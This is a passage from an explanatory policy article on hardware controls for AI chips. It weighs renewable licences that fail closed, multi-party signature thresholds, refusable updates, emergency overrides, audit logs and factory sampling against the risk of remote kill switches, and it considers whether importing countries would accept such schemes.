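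Nvidia could reasonably reply that Reber was arguing against controls that disable chips, and that a compulsory report is much less dangerous. Hackers who broke into Fleet Intelligence might learn where thousands of GPUs were and how busy they had been, but they could not use its read-only agent to shut any down.

Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year, requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. If the check were built into the chip and someone else could withhold the licence, Nvidia could no longer truthfully say that its GPUs have no feature that lets a remote actor disable them.

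## Can a chip fail closed without giving anyone a kill switch?

A chip that needs regular approval can't fail closed without giving someone a kill switch. Failing closed means the chip stops when approval doesn't come, so anyone who can withhold approval can stop it. If it kept running, it would fail open. A chip that checks proofs against fixed rules avoids this problem, but nobody can tighten those rules in response to new dangers or correct mistakes in them. Designers can divide or limit the power to disable chips, but each method makes the approval system weaker or harder to operate.

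### Stopping a chip by doing nothing

Every licence eventually expires, and a chip that fails closed then stops unless it has another. Anyone who can withhold the next licence can therefore stop the chip remotely without sending it anything. Petrie and colleagues accept that this applies to their own proposal, and say that a licence a chip needs for general use is effectively a remote off-switch.

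A certifier could disable an honest operator's chips by withholding a renewal, even if it had promised not to or a law obliged it to renew, because the chip checks only the signature. If licences lasted seven days and a court took two months to order a renewal, the chips would stand idle for more than seven weeks. Automatic renewal doesn't remove this power, because whoever runs the server that signs the licences can change its settings.

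Because a chip keeps working until its current licence runs out, withholding the next one would be a poor way to sabotage it in the middle of a crisis. The tactic would work well for coercion, since the threat may be enough and the certifier loses little by waiting a week.

A certifier can't single out one owner's chips if it can't tell chips apart. Petrie and colleagues suggest something like this for location checks, in which chips would send anonymous pings so that a server wouldn't know which ones to ignore. A licensing scheme could do the same by publishing one weekly approval that works on every chip. The certifier could then stop all the chips or none, and stopping them all would hurt its own country's companies too. But the certifier also couldn't refuse a smuggler, which was the main reason for having licences. Petrie and colleagues add that an authority could defeat the anonymous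 version by answering only the pings that identify their sender.

### Rules that nobody can change

The idea of a guarantee processor in a sealed case began with a more ambitious plan by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad. Each chip would enforce an agreed set of rules by itself and report to nobody, so no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. Nobody could disable a chip by not sending it a message. The rules would also restrict what later rules could contain.

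Both the rules and the checker need this independence, because anyone who can replace the checker's firmware without the owner's agreement can make it reject every proof.

Petrie and colleagues concluded that the original plan was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. Many of the rules governments want depend on things a chip can't observe. For example, a search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the person running it wants to repair or exploit them. Researchers also can't yet define many safety properties precisely enough for an automatic check. And everyone would have to trust that the software and the sealed case were almost flawless before anyone had used them widely.

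Fixed rules also become outdated. Suppose a permanent rule limits training runs to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After five years, a run within the limit could produce a system that would have taken 3.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations when the rule was new. Permanent rules could also be too strict. If they wrongly blocked a harmless kind of program, owners could never run it on those chips.

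A permanent bottom layer could in principle allow corrections but reject any update that added a kill switch. The layer would need a formal definition of a kill switch, and Petrie and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a good one soon. For instance, a limit of one operation per job looks like an ordinary limit on job size but would make the chip useless. They also see little guarantee that the people who could set the rules would agree to restrict themselves.

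### Updates that the operator can refuse

Owners could instead decide whether to install new rules. They would install updates that let them do more and ignore the rest, so the rules could only become more permissive. Aarne and Petrie (2025) call this a ratchet in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the policy companion to their technical report. Nobody could openly use an update to disable a chip, but an attractive update might still contain a hidden off-switch, so owners would need to be able to inspect the code.

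The drawback is that nobody could make an owner fix a loophole. An owner who had found a way to break the rules would have good reason to keep the faulty version.

A ratchet works better if the rules start strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major AI accident after which new chips would block all workloads above a moderate size, and later updates would add exceptions for work that had proved safe. Owners would want these updates, so nobody would have to force owners to install them. Whoever issued the exceptions could withhold some but couldn't take away anything a chip could already do. But the first chips would be of little use for research, and Aarne and Petrie pair the scheme with a pause in the most advanced AI development.

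An owner could also make what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, which locks a set of chips into certain rules for a fixed time and lets outsiders verify that the owner can't back out early. Two rival states could exchange such commitments and renew them well before they expired, so that a failure to renew would serve as a warning. Neither state would gain any power over the other's chips. This suits rivals who want to reassure each other, but it wouldn't constrain smugglers, because they wouldn't make the commitment.

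| Arrangement | Who else can stop a working chip? | Can anyone tighten the rules against the operator's will? |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable licence | The certifier | Yes |
| Rules that expire unless renewed | Whoever can withhold the next version | Yes |
| Fixed local rules | Nobody | No |
| Updates that the operator can refuse | Nobody | No |
| Binding commitment | Nobody | No |

The two right-hand columns match because anyone who can tighten the rules against the operator's will can tighten them until nothing useful runs. A government that wants to tighten the rules on unwilling operators' chips in response to new dangers therefore has to give someone the power to disable those chips. It can choose only who holds that power and how far it extends.

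### Three signatures out of five

The most common proposal is to divide the power among n parties and require any k of them to approve. Suppose five governments act as certifiers, each is able to answer 95% of the time, and their outages are unrelated. If a licence needs all five signatures, the chance that all five are available at a given moment is:

0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.774, or 77%

If any three signatures are enough, the chances of having exactly three, four or five governments available add up to:

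0.021 + 0.204 + 0.774 ≈ 0.999, or 99.9%

Blocking a licence takes n − k + 1 parties. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few, because if two of the five refuse, the other three can still approve. The last column of the table adds the assumption that each government has a 1% chance of having its key stolen each year.

| Signatures needed | Available at a given moment | Governments needed to block | Governments needed to approve wrongly | Chance that thieves get enough keys in a year |
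|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 77% | 1 | 5 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 2 | 4 | 1 in 20 million |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 3 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.997% | 4 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 of 5 | 99.99997% | 5 | 1 | 1 in 20 |

If a licence needs all five governments' signatures, each government has a kill switch. If it needs only three, three governments must refuse before the chips stop, but three that are corrupt or careless with their keys are enough to license the wrong operator. With five governments, the number needed to block a licence and the number needed to approve one wrongly always add up to six, so raising one lowers the other. Adding governments can raise both. If four signatures out of seven are required, it takes four governments to block a licence and four to approve one wrongly, and a licence is available 99.98% of the time. However, there are more keys to guard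 and more governments to persuade.

The 77% figure understates how practical unanimity is, because the governments don't have to sign at the same moment. An operator who starts a few days early could collect each signature as that government's servers come back online. Starting early doesn't help if a government refuses to sign.

The calculation also assumes that the governments fail independently. If all five stored their keys in the same model of security device, one flaw could expose every key. If three of the five were close allies, they could together stop the chips or license whatever they liked. A country outside the alliance would see little difference between this and a single certifier.

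### Separating new rules from old ones

Licences can require fewer signatures than rule changes. In the arrangement that Aarne and Petrie consider simple and workable, every approver must sign a new set of rules, which then expires after, say, three months. If the approvers can't all agree on new rules, a smaller number of them, perhaps a majority or even one, can extend the current ones. No single government could then impose a restriction on its own, or shut the chips down by refusing to sign.

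Without the extension, any approver could threaten to let the rules expire to win concessions. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a government secretly learns to bypass the gates on its own chips and then refuses to sign anything, stopping everyone else's chips while its own keep running.

But if one signature is enough for an extension, a government could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder but brings back some of the power to block, since two of three approvers could threaten to block the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a tamper-resistant device that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

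Unanimity also lets the most risk-tolerant government block new safety restrictions. If four approvers wanted an urgent restriction and the fifth thought the danger exaggerated, the old rules would stay. Aarne and Petrie see some value in this, since each restriction would reflect a consensus, but a large group could be too slow for a technology that changes quickly.

### Limits on the damage, and emergency overrides

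Limiting how much a chip slows down without an approval protects everyone who lacks one. If a chip always kept at least half its normal speed, a country that lost its licences would keep half its computing power, and a smuggler's chips would keep half their value.

A cap based on the type of work could be more selective. If the baseline rules permanently allowed popular AI models and other common programs, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, most chips used only to run finished models would need no licence. Refusing a licence could then stop a country from training new models but not from using the ones it had. But nobody could withdraw approval from a model that later turned out to be dangerous, and the gate would have to identify approved programs reliably.

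An emergency override would restore a chip when the normal process failed, but if operators held the override themselves, smugglers would use it too. A single-use reserve on each chip, such as 30 days of operation, would limit this abuse, although it would still help thieves, as a grace period would. The chip could record in its attestation that it had used the reserve.

A court or neutral agency that holds the override is in effect another certifier, whose signature is enough by itself. This arrangement protects operators from a hostile certifier but gives thieves another key to steal. An override that unlocked the whole fleet at once would be the most useful in a disaster but also the most valuable to steal, so it would make sense for each override to cover one site and expire.

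### What logs and inspections can catch

A public log of refusals could discourage abuse. Operators would post their signed licence requests in a record that no single party controlled, where anyone could see how long each request had waited and which governments had not signed. If requests from one country regularly took nine days and all the others took one, the certifiers would have to explain why.

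The log couldn't restart a chip. It would also show roughly how many chips an operator had and when the operator used them, which companies and armed forces prefer to keep secret. A certifier might refuse for a good reason that it couldn't publish, such as an intelligence report about smuggling.

Secret approvals are harder to expose. A signed licence proves that a government approved it, but Petrie and Aarne note that proving a government did not sign something would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key. This matters if a state says some of its chips have gone missing and its rivals suspect it of still licensing them. Petrie suggests that security blocks could one day keep a tamper-resistant record of the computations they allow. That record might expose secret use if inspectors could obtain the chips.

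Published designs and inspections address a different fear, that the chip contains an off-switch besides the official one. Petrie and Aarne argue that a separate guarantee processor could be small and simple enough to publish without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. Publication may not be enough, because experts can miss a subtle weakness in a finished design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the NSA weakened two American encryption standards, and recommend that rival states justify each design choice to one another as they make it. Designing the processor this way would take longer than adapting a commercial product.

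Somebody also has to check that the factory followed the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one finished device in every 1,000. If 1,000 devices contained a backdoor, the chance of picking at least one of them would be:

1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63%

With 10,000 compromised devices, the chance rises to more than 99.99%. Sampling is therefore a good defense against mass disablement, because an attacker who wants to stop a country's computing has to plant the backdoor in many chips. It is much less effective against a thief who needs only one compromised device to steal an AI model.

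These figures assume that the examiners always recognise the backdoor when they see it. If they recognised it only half the time, the 63% would fall to 39%. Detailed imaging usually destroys a chip, but losing one in 1,000 would add only about 0.1% to the cost of a fleet. Aarne and Petrie also recommend independent testing and constant supervision of factories, which would probably cost far more.

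None of this restrains the certifier, who could still refuse to renew the licence of a chip that had passed every inspection.

### Would other countries accept it?

In the 2026 feasibility survey, Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative because the main objection to it is political rather than technical. Others have proposed sharing the power to disable chips among independent jurisdictions, but Ansari finds that nobody has designed such a system in detail. Joint approval of individual training runs has no prototype, and O'Gara and colleagues list licensing by several parties as a subject for research.

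Supporters often compare these schemes to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Ansari notes that the agency works with the consent of its member states and can't shut down their facilities remotely. A renewable chip licence would go considerably further.

The reports on flexible guarantees suggest several international arrangements:

- **A licence from any one of several major states.** All of them would have to refuse before a chip stopped. A friendly government could therefore protect an honest operator, but it could also protect a smuggler.
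- **A mutual veto.** Each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing. Aarne and Petrie don't expect the blocs to use this power regularly, but countries that were falling behind could use the threat to make the leaders slow down or share their technology.
- **Hardware from rival blocs.** Two guarantee processors, one made by each side, would have to agree before anything passed through. This might raise the extra cost of security from 5% to 10%. If disagreement locked the device, as Aarne and Petrie suggest it might, either side could stop the chip by sabotaging its own processor.
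- **Verification without enforcement.** Chips would prove what they had done, and states would punish violations by other means. Nobody would gain a new way to disable a chip.

Aarne and Petrie think the last of these would probably be the most stable if it dealt with the underlying risks. In their simple model of two rivals, keeping an agreement is worth 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Breaking the agreement first doesn't pay if:

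value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a state should keep to the agreement unless it has more than a 74% chance of winning. This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions, and falls to about 56% if winning is worth twice as much as the agreement. Under verification alone, the other side can respond as soon as it detects a violation, so the first to cheat gains only a small lead. Under enforced rules, a state that secretly defeats its own gates could get much further ahead while its rivals' chips are still locked.

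A country that imports all its AI chips would object that renewable licences give its supplier more power than a ban on new sales does. A sales ban leaves the country with the chips it already has, which may stay useful for years, but a supplier that withheld licence renewals could stop those chips within days or weeks. The arrangement would also be lopsided, because a country that makes its own chips could gradually leave by producing ungated ones, which an importer could not do.

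The importer might also have little say over the rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver, but a country could still be outvoted within its group. They also warn that a majority could write a seemingly neutral rule that slowed a type of chip or model used mainly by one state. An importer that expected this would have a strong reason to find another supplier or develop its own chips.

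An importer might accept fail-closed chips in return for better access, since O'Gara and colleagues think exporters might sell more freely if they trusted the controls inside the chips. The importer would be wise to insist that a government it trusts could renew its licences without anyone else's signature, and that its hospitals and public services could run approved programs without a licence. The exporter would probably resist the first demand, because that government could also keep smuggled chips running.
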